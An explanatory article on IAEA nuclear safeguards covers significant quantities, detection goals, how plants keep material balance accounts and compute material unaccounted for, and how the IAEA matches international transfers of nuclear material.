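# Nuclear Material Accounting and Safeguards, and What They Offer for Tracking AI Chips

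## What safeguards are meant to detect, and who agreed to them

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses to check that uranium, plutonium and thorium stay in peaceful use. A state that accepts safeguards keeps records of these materials and reports what it holds, and IAEA inspectors compare the reports with what they find on site. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's figures for 2025 as nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. Inspectors look for missing material and report it, but they do not guard a state's material and cannot seize it.

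### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which can sustain a fast chain reaction, and almost none exists in nature in usable form. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the lighter isotope (a variant of the same element with a different mass) that uranium weapons depend on. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. A state that wants a weapon therefore has to manufacture the material in plants that are expensive to build and hard to run. The remaining steps can be quick by comparison. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components in seven to ten days.

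Enrichment is the uranium route. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant must use their small difference in mass to separate them. Most modern plants convert uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, which leave slightly more uranium-235 near the centre and slightly less at the wall. Each centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so operators link many in series. Power reactors typically run on uranium with a few per cent of uranium-235. The IAEA classifies uranium as low-enriched below 20% and highly enriched at 20% or above, and it treats highly enriched uranium as directly usable in a weapon.

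The plutonium route to a weapon starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. Every uranium-fuelled reactor therefore makes plutonium as it operates. The plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive fission products. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then be used in new reactor fuel or in a weapon.

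Both technologies have civilian uses, and most of the steps toward a bomb are also steps toward a power station. An enrichment plant is therefore weak evidence of what its owner intends, but an inspector can try to find out where the plant's output went.

### The aim of a comprehensive agreement

Most states under safeguards have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

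Diversion here means removing material from peaceful use. The words about unknown purposes mean that the IAEA does not have to find a weapon or prove an intention. If a state cannot show where a large enough amount of plutonium went, that alone is the kind of event the system is meant to detect. Safeguards are also meant to deter diversion, but the IAEA concedes in its glossary that the deterrent effect is essentially impossible to quantify, and assumes only that it grows with the chance of being caught.

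The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) derives three working objectives from this aim. Inspectors are to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. The third needs different tools from the first two because the state's accounts contain no record of such material or activities for inspectors to check.

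The states that negotiated INFCIRC/153 also wrote limits into it. Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so it excludes mines and ore processing. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must protect commercial secrets and must avoid undue interference in the running of plants. Paragraph 14 also lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the IAEA. The agency then learns the total quantity and composition of the material but receives no classified knowledge of its military use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) mentions continuing consultations between the IAEA and states that plan naval nuclear propulsion.

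### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

INFCIRC/153 does not put numbers on "significant" or "timely", but the IAEA has. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. Its time limits for detection are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon components. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, set out these limits in a 2005 conference paper, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The table shows them alongside the IAEA's quantities and conversion times.

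| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | One month |
| Unirradiated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
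| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For uranium, the figures count only the uranium-235, so the total weight of material depends on its enrichment. About 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment contains 25 kg of uranium-235, as does 125 kg at 20%. Seventy-five kilograms is the amount in 1.5 tonnes of reactor fuel at 5% enrichment, or in roughly 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

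In a June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees safeguards, noted that inspectors had lacked access to Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year and described verification as "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice" (IAEA, 2026). Part of that stock is highly enriched, and the ordinary goal for such material is to detect any diversion within a month.

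Critics find these numbers too lenient, and the table partly supports them on timing. The IAEA estimates that converting metal into components takes seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still discover the loss after the components were finished. But the conversion estimates are cautious and err on the short side. They assume that every plant is ready and that the state has already built and tested the non-nuclear parts, and they leave out transport and final assembly.

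The IAEA defends the significant quantity as a planning figure that allows for unavoidable losses in processing. It warns against the common mistake of confusing this figure with a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction under given conditions. This defence does not show that the figure for plutonium, 8 kg, is low enough. The plutonium bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kg, so 8 kg allows for some waste by a builder who copies that design but is too high for one who needs less.

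Lyman himself objects mostly to how confident inspectors must be of detecting a loss. An advisory group set the standard in the 1970s at a 90 to 95% chance of detection with a 5% rate of false alarms. He argues that after the September 2001 attacks the public accepted more false alarms at airports in exchange for fewer misses, and that plutonium deserves at least the same treatment. A single significant quantity also matters more to a terrorist group that wants only one or two weapons than to a state that could produce material in bulk.

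The IAEA has moved towards adjusting its effort from state to state. Its 2016 guidance still assumes that a weapon becomes possible once a certain amount of material is missing, and that converting the material takes a certain time. But the timeliness goals no longer apply uniformly. Lyman noted in 2005 that the agency could lengthen them in states where it had found no sign of undeclared material, and he saw this as a weakening. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the Director General describes a method for estimating how long a given state would need to complete each technically plausible route to a weapon. The significant quantity remains the unit of these estimates, and the shortest routes and most sensitive materials get the most inspection. He also says the work has to fit within existing resources, which may explain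 why nobody has tightened the numbers. A lower threshold would mean more inspections everywhere, and at some plants the present one is already smaller than the measurement error.

### From single reactors to whole states

Safeguards first applied to particular pieces of equipment. The IAEA's Statute, in force since 29 July 1957, allowed the agency to apply safeguards to material and facilities it had helped to supply, and to anything else states asked it to cover. In 1961 the Board approved the first detailed rules, which covered reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, and inspectors made their first field inspection the following year. By 1968 the rules, then set out in document INFCIRC/66, also covered larger reactors and reprocessing, conversion and fuel fabrication plants.

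Agreements of this type are item-specific, meaning they cover only the reactor, fuel or heavy water on the list. A country could admit inspectors to an imported reactor while running a plant of its own that the inspectors had no right to enter.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect on 5 March 1970, closed that gap for most of its members. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and must sign an agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The Board approved INFCIRC/153 as the template for these agreements in April 1971.

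The change extended safeguards to more material but prohibited fewer uses of it. An item-specific agreement bars a state from using the listed items for any military purpose, whereas a comprehensive agreement bars only explosives, which makes paragraph 14 possible. The Additional Protocol of 1997, a later supplement, gives inspectors more information and access for finding material that a state never declared.

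### Who accepts how much

According to the IAEA's report, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by 30 June 2025. *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* ("The IAEA reveals the world's nuclear reckoning"), an article on the Egyptian news site El Balad, summarises the agency's findings for the whole of 2025. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year, 182 of them under comprehensive agreements, and reached conclusions for 179. For 75 states, it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude only that the material they had declared had stayed in peaceful use.

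The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each has made a voluntary offer under which it lists some or all of its civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. According to the IAEA, the offers were made partly to address the concern that inspections would put other members' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The lists exclude weapons programmes, and a state can withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of its agreement.

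States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol. The original version, published in 1974, suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures. A state under it does not have to give the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material or admit inspectors. It must still report imports and exports of the material each year and provide design information before bringing any into a facility. This version is weak because the IAEA has to take the state's word that it qualifies.

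In 2005 the Board recognised this and approved a revised text. The revised text restores the initial report and the right to inspect, and it excludes any state that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one. By mid-2025, 86 states operated under the revised text and 13 under the original. El Balad reported that the number under the original had fallen to 11 by the end of the year. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about the states still under the original text.

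Some states remain outside comprehensive safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and has admitted no inspectors since 2009. Three non-nuclear-weapon members of the treaty had no agreement in force at the end of 2025, although the European Union reported that Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. The near-universal count of agreements therefore somewhat overstates the system's coverage, since none of the nine states that have nuclear weapons is subject to full accounting.

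### Item facilities and bulk facilities

How well inspectors can check an account depends heavily on the material's physical form. In item facilities, which include most reactors and stores of reactor fuel, all material stays in separate, identifiable units. For the basic check, inspectors count the fuel assemblies against the list, read their identification numbers and take measurements to confirm that they are genuine and intact. By Lyman's figures, two spent assemblies from a common type of power reactor hold about one significant quantity of plutonium, so an operator could lose that much from a storage pool only by losing two large, numbered, highly radioactive objects.

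A bulk facility handles material as powder, liquid or gas, or in pieces too small and numerous to identify one by one, such as fuel pellets. Conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants are all bulk facilities. Because the material can't be counted item by item, the operator weighs, samples and analyses it, and every result has some error. Some material also sticks to pipes, filters and the insides of equipment, where the operator can often only estimate the amount.

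Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant, while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. Lyman gives the example of Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Eight kilograms is about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through it annually, and measurement errors at such plants were typically around 1%. An inspector could not tell from the books alone whether a shortfall of one significant quantity was due to theft or ordinary measurement error.

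The same material can change several times between bulk form, which has to be measured, and items that can be counted. A fabrication plant receives powder and ships finished assemblies, a reactor keeps them whole, and a reprocessing plant cuts them up and dissolves them. Where one site handles both forms, the operator may divide it into separate accounting areas so that uncertainty in the bulk measurements does not affect the accounts for the items.

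## How a nuclear facility keeps its books

The IAEA's accounts begin with plant operators' records. An operator weighs a cylinder of uranium or reads the number on a fuel assembly, enters the result in a ledger and reports it to a national authority. The authority checks the report and sends it to the IAEA. INFCIRC/153 requires every state with a comprehensive agreement to run such a system, and a group of states may run one together. In the European Union, a regional authority, Euratom, collects the operators' accounts and reports to the IAEA.

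### From the plant to Vienna

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) sets out what each party does when a fuel plant receives a cylinder of uranium. The operator tells the national authority that the cylinder is coming, and the authority notifies the IAEA in advance. When the cylinder arrives, the operator weighs it, compares the result with the shipper's figure and decides whether to accept it. If the operator accepts the cylinder, it adds it to the list of items on site and to the general ledger, which keeps a running total. The authority audits the receipt. The operator then drafts a report, which the authority completes and sends to the IAEA.

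The IAEA advises operators to assign accounting to a unit separate from the people who run the process. It also wants the national authority to be independent of anyone who operates or promotes nuclear plants. States have a practical reason to comply, because the IAEA considers the authority's independence and effectiveness when it decides how intensively to inspect.

National authorities also use the accounts to detect theft by employees, and many have promised a supplier country that they will keep track of the uranium it sold them. They may therefore demand more detail from operators than the IAEA does.

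### Areas, measurement points and batches

Operators keep a separate account for each material balance area, which is an area inside or outside a facility where they can determine the quantity of material in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the physical inventory (what is actually there). The area's border has to run through places where operators can measure these transfers. Most facilities form a single area.

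Key measurement points are the places where material appears in a form that the operator can measure, to determine either inventory or flow. In its guide for states on providing information, the IAEA (2016) gives a typical reactor three inventory points: the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel store. It also gives three flow points, for fuel arriving at the site, leaving the core and leaving the site.

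An operator who moves an assembly from the fresh fuel store into the core does not report the move to the IAEA, because the area still contains the same amount of material. A transfer into or out of the area changes how much it should contain, so the IAEA's total would be wrong if the agency did not know about it. Leaving out internal moves also keeps the reports short and reveals less about how the plant runs.

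Operators have to report some internal changes because these alter the account totals even though no material has crossed the border. Fuel in a reactor core loses uranium and gains plutonium. An enrichment plant turns natural uranium into enriched and depleted uranium, which normally have separate accounts.

Under this arrangement, the balance can show a shortfall for the area as a whole, but not whether the material disappeared from a storeroom or from the process line. Operators therefore typically keep separate accounts for parts of an area, which help them trace a loss and can make the IAEA's checks easier. At a reactor, inspectors need to see separate records for the two fuel stores and the core.

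A complex plant may also have several official areas. A fuel fabrication plant, for example, can have one for incoming material, one for the process and one for finished fuel. Disagreements with the supplier's measurements then stay in the receiving area, and processing losses and errors stay in the process area. The process area's balance also excludes the large stocks of feed and finished fuel, so a small discrepancy in the process is easier to see.

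Reports to the IAEA describe material in batches. A batch is a portion of material that the operator handles as a unit and can describe with a single set of specifications or measurements. One fuel assembly can be a batch, and so can twenty similar drums.

The handbook's example inventory for a bulk plant lists ten containers of uranium dioxide powder as one batch. The first weighs 25,973 grams full and 1,504 grams empty, so it holds 24,469 grams of powder. Uranium makes up 87.2% of the powder, or 21,337 grams, and 2.9% of that uranium, or 619 grams, is uranium-235. The ten containers together hold about 213 kg of uranium, including about 6.2 kg of uranium-235. The operator applies the same two percentages to every container, so an error in either would affect the whole batch.

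### The reports and their deadlines

A state files four kinds of accounting report.

| Report | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material under the agreement, preferably listed by batch | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
| Inventory change report | Every increase or decrease in an area, by batch | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or the operator established it |
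| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present on the day of the physical inventory, with its location and weight | Together with the material balance report |
| Material balance report | Opening inventory, totals for each type of change, book inventory, closing physical inventory and the difference between the last two | 30 days after the physical inventory |

The initial report is the starting point for all the IAEA's later accounting. It must include waste that the operator has set aside in storage and material in non-nuclear use, even if the state plans to ask for an exemption for that material.

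Each entry in an inventory change report has a code for the type of change. The IAEA's model for these reports, *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017), includes codes for imports, exports, transfers within the country, plutonium production, uranium consumed in a reactor, waste and accidental loss. An entry for a transfer also names the shipper and the receiver. Other codes give the material's physical and chemical form and show whether the operator measured the batch or took the figure from another area. States report plutonium and enriched uranium in grams, and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in kilograms.

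The material balance report gives only totals, not individual batches, and the physical inventory listing supplies the detail behind the report's closing figure. Even if an area is empty on the inventory date, both reports are due, so the IAEA can tell whether the area is empty or a report is missing.

These deadlines are slow compared with the IAEA's detection goals. Uranium that arrives at a plant on 1 October need not appear in a report until 30 November. Most plants take a physical inventory about once a year, and the IAEA typically allows no more than 14 months between its own inventory verifications. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of separated plutonium within a month, so it cannot rely on routine reports alone. For unusual events such as a possible loss of material, it expects a special report within 72 hours.

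### Corrections and the audit trail

States can correct their reports, but the original entries stay on file and the IAEA keeps a record of every change. A correction cites the numbers of the earlier report and the entry it replaces. It must be made in the same kind of report, so only another inventory change report can correct an inventory change. The model format also has codes for deleting an entry and for adding one to an old report.

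In an IAEA example, an area starts with 250 kg and ships 100 kg, which leaves 150 kg on the books. The operator later finds that the shipment was 105 kg. The state replaces the old entry, and the book figure falls to 145 kg. If the accounting period has already closed, the state must also correct the material balance report and the physical inventory listing.

An error in a shipping record probably changed the physical inventory because the operator had taken the weight of the remaining material from the records. A fresh weighing would have found 145 kg, and the operator would have discovered the mistake by comparing this with the books.

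The rules set no deadline for corrections, although the IAEA expects states to make them as soon as they see the need. Twice a year, it sends each state a statement that includes the time between original reports and their corrections. In one of the IAEA's examples, an operator forgot to subtract the weight of the drums from several batches and noticed only months later.

Each entry in the plant's ledger refers to a numbered document, which leads back to the original weighing or laboratory analysis. An auditor can trace entries back to find any that have no measurement behind them, and trace measurements forward to find material that never reached the ledger. Neither check would catch a false weight that the operator had copied correctly into every later document.

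### Closing the balance

At the end of each accounting period the operator compares two figures. The book inventory is what the area should contain:

**Book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases**

The physical inventory is what the operator finds by counting and measuring. The difference between the two is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

**MUF = book inventory − physical inventory**

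The formula applies the conservation of mass, as J. T. Markin explains in the first chapter of *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (1989), a Los Alamos training manual that K. K. S. Pillay compiled. If every measurement were perfect and nothing had gone missing, the material that entered an area would equal the material that left plus any growth in the stock, but in practice each term is an estimate.

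Taking the physical inventory can mean shutting down the process. The operator may empty the equipment completely, empty part of it or measure the material while the plant runs. Staff move the items within reach and put a coloured label on each one they have recorded, so that nobody counts it twice. The IAEA advises having the lists checked by people who did not prepare them.

The following balance for a bulk plant is invented.

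| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 120.0 |
| Received, by the shipper's figure | +300.0 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | −0.6 |
| Shipped | −290.0 |
| Measured waste | −2.0 |
| **Book inventory** | **127.4** |
| Physical inventory at the end | 126.1 |
| **MUF** | **1.3** |

The operator first records the shipper's figure of 300.0 kg, as the rules require, then measures the delivery and finds 299.4 kg. The shipper/receiver difference is the shipper's figure minus the receiver's, here 0.6 kg. The operator deducts it so that the books match the plant's own measurement, whatever an investigation later finds. Without the deduction, MUF would be 1.9 kg, and almost a third of it would come from the two plants' different measurements of the delivery.

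A positive MUF means the operator found less material than the books show, and a negative one means more. The IAEA treats MUF as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, not as a sign of diversion in itself. Whether 1.3 kg is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure.

The next period opens with the 126.1 kg that the operator found, so the missing 1.3 kg no longer appears in the books. A plant that lost 1.3 kg every year would report the same small figure each time. To catch this, authorities also add up MUF over successive periods. Random errors should partly cancel out, while a steady loss or a faulty scale makes the sum grow. At an unnamed fuel fabrication plant described by the IAEA, the sum rose every period until the agency and the state worked out how much each measurement point contributed and removed the bias.

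### Why a reactor should balance exactly

At an item facility the expected MUF is zero. The handbook's sample ledger for an imaginary power station opens with 702 fuel items. The operator ships 70, receives 100, and then ships 34 and another 70, which leaves 628. The physical count is also 628. If it had been 627, the operator would have had to look for a missing assembly or a paperwork mistake, since measurement error could not explain the gap.

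The weights in this ledger also agree, with both the books and the physical inventory showing 109,865,006 grams of uranium, or almost 110 tonnes. No operator could weigh the uranium in a reactor's fuel that precisely. The figures match because both use each assembly's recorded weight, which stays the same as long as the assembly is intact.

Some of those recorded weights are calculated. The specimen ledger deducts 682 kg of uranium that the reactor consumed, a figure an operator works out from the history of the fuel. The operator also calculates how much plutonium has formed in a spent assembly and reports the result under the code for a measured quantity, although nobody has measured it. A MUF of zero at a reactor is therefore good evidence that all the assemblies are there, but it cannot confirm how much plutonium they contain.

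A bulk facility has no such fixed weights. Its MUF should vary around zero from one period to the next because of measurement errors and material left in the equipment. A MUF of exactly zero year after year would be suspicious, because real measurements do not agree that well.

### Waste "by difference"

Waste is one of the hardest parts of a balance to measure. It contains a little nuclear material spread unevenly through a mixture of other things, so measurements of it are much less certain than measurements of liquid in a tank. An operator might be tempted to skip the measurement and calculate the amount of nuclear material in the waste from the rest of the account.

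In the invented balance, the books show 129.4 kg before any deduction for waste, and the physical inventory is 126.1 kg. An operator who had not measured the waste could enter the 3.3 kg difference as waste. The book inventory would then equal the physical inventory, so MUF would be zero.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book figure before waste (B), minus the waste (W), minus the physical inventory (P), or MUF = B − W − P. An operator who estimates waste by difference sets W equal to B − P, so MUF becomes (B − P) − (B − P), which is always zero. Whether a thief had taken 1.3 kg or 3 kg, the accounts would record the loss as waste.

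The IAEA's reporting rules exclude this shortcut. Its model format accepts discarded material as a decrease only if the operator has measured the quantity or estimated it from measurements. The same objection applies to a method Markin describes, which estimates the material inside process equipment from the difference between what has gone in and what has come out. The estimate may be useful for running a plant, but if it serves as the closing inventory, it will always agree with the books because both are calculated from the same inputs and outputs.

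Leaving waste out of the accounts has the opposite effect, because the missing material then appears as MUF. The IAEA gives the example of an unnamed plant processing highly enriched uranium, where cumulative MUF rose for several years and worried both the agency and the state. Investigators found that a major cause was uranium in waste that the operator had neither analysed nor entered in the books. If the operator had calculated the waste by difference, the accounts would have balanced and given no reason to investigate.

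Some waste stays at the plant because the operator cannot recover the nuclear material in it for the time being. This waste comes off the area's inventory but remains under safeguards, so the operator has to keep separate records of it. If the operator later returns a batch to the process, it has to calculate the amount returned using the same factors it used for the original deduction, because a change of method would itself create a gain or a loss.

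### How far the comparison with a bank holds

The IAEA compares nuclear accounting with bank accounting. Guards and vaults discourage robbers from outside, but they do less to stop employees who already have access. Accounting shows that money is missing regardless of who took it or how, but only after the theft. A bank therefore needs both physical security and accounting, and accounting matters more when many people handle the money every day. The national authority corresponds to the bank's internal auditors, and the IAEA to its external auditors.

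The comparison with a bank is weakest for material in bulk form. Banknotes can be counted exactly, but two honest laboratories that analyse the same drum of uranium oxide will usually get slightly different results. A bulk plant therefore has to expect some discrepancy even when nothing is wrong, whereas a bank can treat any shortfall as an error or a theft.

A nuclear operator also has to follow batches of material to show where it came from, whereas a bank does not need to know which customer brought in a particular note. Unlike money in a vault, nuclear material can change into something else while it is in the account. When uranium in a reactor turns into plutonium, the operator has to move it from one ledger to another based on a calculation.

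A national authority can be a good internal auditor if an employee is stealing from a plant. But if the government itself has ordered the diversion, the authority works for the thief, however independent it is of the nuclear industry. The IAEA's claim that accounts reveal every kind of loss depends on the assumption, stated in the handbook, that nobody has tampered with the accounting system. A government that controls both the operator and the authority could produce false records that agree with each other, so inspectors also have to measure the material themselves.

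## How transfers between facilities and countries are matched

A government can falsify its own plants' records so that they agree with each other, but when it exports nuclear material, the importing government also records the transfer. Both governments report the transfer to the IAEA, which compares their reports in a process called transit matching. A shipment with no matching receipt may mean that material disappeared on the way, while a receipt with no matching shipment may mean that the exporter's accounts are incomplete.

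### One shipment of reactor fuel

Suppose a fabricator in one country sells 40 fuel assemblies to a reactor in another. Each assembly contains 450 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5%, so the shipment contains 18 tonnes of uranium.

The exporting state must tell the IAEA in advance about any shipment of more than one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the IAEA's INFCIRC/153 multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment:

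**18,000 kg × 0.045² = 36.45 effective kilograms**

A single assembly would come to 0.91, below the limit. But shipments to the same country within three months count together, so a second assembly in that period would require notice.

The notice is normally due at least two weeks before the fabricator prepares the fuel for shipping. It identifies the fuel, the accounting area it will leave and the country it is going to, and gives the expected dates of packing, dispatch and arrival. The notice gives inspectors time to check the fuel and seal the containers. They need to announce such a visit only 24 hours ahead, but they may not delay the shipment.

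The importing state sends its own notice no later than the day it takes responsibility for the fuel. The notice includes where and when the reactor staff expect to unpack the fuel so that inspectors can be there, but the staff do not have to wait for them.

The two governments decide where responsibility for the fuel passes, for example at a port or at the reactor gate, but it must pass by the time the fuel reaches its destination. Countries along the route do not become responsible just because the fuel crosses their territory or travels on their ships. One of the two trading states is therefore always responsible for the fuel. A state that suspects a loss must send the IAEA a special report, and a significant delay on the way can also be a reason to send one.

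After the transfer, the exporter reports a decrease in its inventory and the importer reports an increase. The importer uses the exporter's figures, even if it intends to measure the material later. At a power reactor, the importer usually doesn't measure the material at all, and the IAEA says shipper/receiver differences do not normally arise there.

### When the receiver measures something else

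A fabrication plant that receives uranium powder, by contrast, can weigh and analyse it. The plant records any shipper/receiver difference as a separate entry, dated to the day it adjusts its books. The IAEA says this can be months or even years after the delivery. Ideally, the plant also repeats the batch name the shipper used, so that the IAEA can connect the difference with the original receipt.

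INFCIRC/153 calls an entry that records a difference between the shipper's and receiver's measurements an adjustment rather than a correction. Both plants may have measured competently, so the accounts keep both results. If the shipper later finds that it misread its scale, it corrects its report, and the receiver must also correct the receipt so that the two agree.

The importer copies the exporter's figure, so a match between the two reports is weak evidence about quantity. It shows that the importer has acknowledged the shipment, but the reports would match even if the drums held less than the stated amount. A shortage shows up only when the receiver measures the contents and reports a difference.

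The IAEA advises national authorities to set limits for these differences, based on how accurately the two plants can measure, and to investigate any difference that exceeds them. Inspectors may also investigate the causes. In extreme cases, the state must send a special report. The plants may also have a financial reason to resolve a difference, since one of them could have paid for uranium it did not receive.

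Transfers of spent fuel are harder to match because the reactor operator only calculates the plutonium content, and the reprocessing plant is the first to measure it. At the Tokai plant in Japan, there was a large difference between the calculated and measured amounts.

### How the IAEA matches the reports

Software makes the first attempt to match transfers. The IAEA received reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a report from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Around 500,000 of these were transfers within or between countries. The software matched about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of those between countries.

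IAEA staff then try to match the remaining three-quarters of international transfers by hand. Gilligan and colleagues don't say how many stay unmatched after that, but they object to cases staying open "for months, years, or even decades". They suggest that the IAEA publish each country's unmatched transfers in its annual safeguards report, and they expect the publicity to make governments take the problem more seriously.

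Domestic transfers are probably easier to match because one authority can check both the shipment and the receipt before it reports to the IAEA. In an IAEA example, a country gives every domestic shipment a number that the receiver has to include in its receipt. If no receipt with that number arrives, the system alerts the national authority, which contacts the plant.

Small differences in reporting are enough to stop the software from matching transfers between countries. It works best when both reports give the same batch name and amount. If a plant combines deliveries from two suppliers into one batch, an IAEA analyst has to work out what went into it. Sometimes the two countries disagree about whether a uranium concentrate is pure enough for full accounting, so the importer reports a receipt but the exporter files no inventory change.

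At a meeting at Oak Ridge in February 2016, officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, Euratom and the IAEA worked through practice cases about an imaginary country called Neptune. In one, Neptune had reported an export and learned two weeks later that the ship had broken down and returned without delivering it. In another, Neptune had named a decommissioned plant as the foreign recipient.

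Trade with the five nuclear-weapon states causes its own matching problems because these states report transfers voluntarily, under a separate IAEA document, INFCIRC/207. A shipper may report a transfer when the receiver does not, and the reports can leave out details that the software needs. *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker, 2014) recommended a common set of reporting practices for these states.

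INFCIRC/153 provides a separate check for exports to any place where the material will not be under IAEA safeguards. The exporting state must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months of accepting responsibility for the material.

The IAEA periodically sends each country a list of its unmatched shipments and receipts. The national authority searches its records, asks the plants involved and replies with whatever explanation or documents it has. To keep the lists manageable, the IAEA leaves out very small transfers, below thresholds it set in 1985, but states must still report these transfers. The table compares the thresholds with the much larger quantities that require advance notice, which are derived from the definition of the effective kilogram.

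| Material | Advance notice required above | Left off the lists at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 16 g |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.23 kg of uranium | 50 g of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to 4.5% | 494 kg of uranium | 150 g of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 20 kg |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% uranium-235 or less) | 20 tonnes | 30 kg |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 40 kg |

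For plutonium and enriched uranium, the threshold for the lists is one five-hundredth of a significant quantity, so the IAEA asks about transfers far smaller than the amount needed for a weapon.

Gilligan and colleagues conclude that inaccurate reports delay matching more than late ones do. This makes transit matching less useful for detecting losses, because a real loss would at first look like another of many clerical errors. Cases also become harder to resolve the longer they stay open.

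### Where full accounting starts

Under paragraph 34(c) of INFCIRC/153, full accounting for uranium or thorium of the required purity begins when the material leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when a country imports it.

Uranium normally leaves a mill as ore concentrate, often called yellowcake, which usually needs further purification. A state must tell the IAEA the quantity, composition and destination of any concentrate it exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the quantity and composition of any it imports, unless the material is specifically for non-nuclear use. States may report this in an annual summary, although the IAEA would prefer monthly or quarterly reports. Many states also voluntarily report exports to nuclear-weapon states.

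Some mills produce concentrate pure enough to qualify under paragraph 34(c), so it needs full accounting straight away. If the state is unsure whether a concentrate qualifies, it can invite the IAEA to visit and help decide.

States with an Additional Protocol also declare the location and capacity of their mines, their total annual production and their larger stocks of concentrate. They do not have to account for each batch, but some governments track every drum from the mill onwards.

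Material can go missing at this early stage, as it did in Libya. In March 2023, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told member states that inspectors visiting a Libyan site outside government control had found ten drums missing. The drums held about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium as ore concentrate, which Libya had previously declared. The IAEA had planned to inspect the site in 2022 but postponed the visit because of the security situation.

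Armed forces based in eastern Libya soon said they had found the drums a few kilometres from the store. Later that month, the IAEA confirmed that most of the uranium had turned up.

The missing concentrate posed little immediate danger. It contained about 18 kg of uranium-235, roughly a quarter of a significant quantity, and anyone who wanted to use it in a weapon would have needed to purify, convert and enrich it first. But inspectors discovered the loss only because they visited the site. A government that does not control a store can only repeat its last known figure in its declarations, and there was no foreign customer to report that the drums had not arrived.

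### How material leaves the accounts

Safeguards on nuclear material end permanently (called "termination") when the IAEA decides that the material has been consumed, is too dilute for any relevant nuclear use or has become "practicably irrecoverable". Ordinary examples are thorium in fluorescent lamps and uranium in coloured glass. The state must request termination and may remove the material from its accounts only after the IAEA agrees.

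INFCIRC/153 gives no concentration at which material becomes irrecoverable, so the decision to terminate safeguards depends on a judgement about how hard recovery would be. For waste, the IAEA considers termination only after the operator has fixed the material in something like glass, concrete or bitumen. If a country later wants to recover the material, it should consult the IAEA before processing it. The reporting system has no code for bringing material back under safeguards after termination, so the IAEA advises countries to enter it as an accidental gain and explain why.

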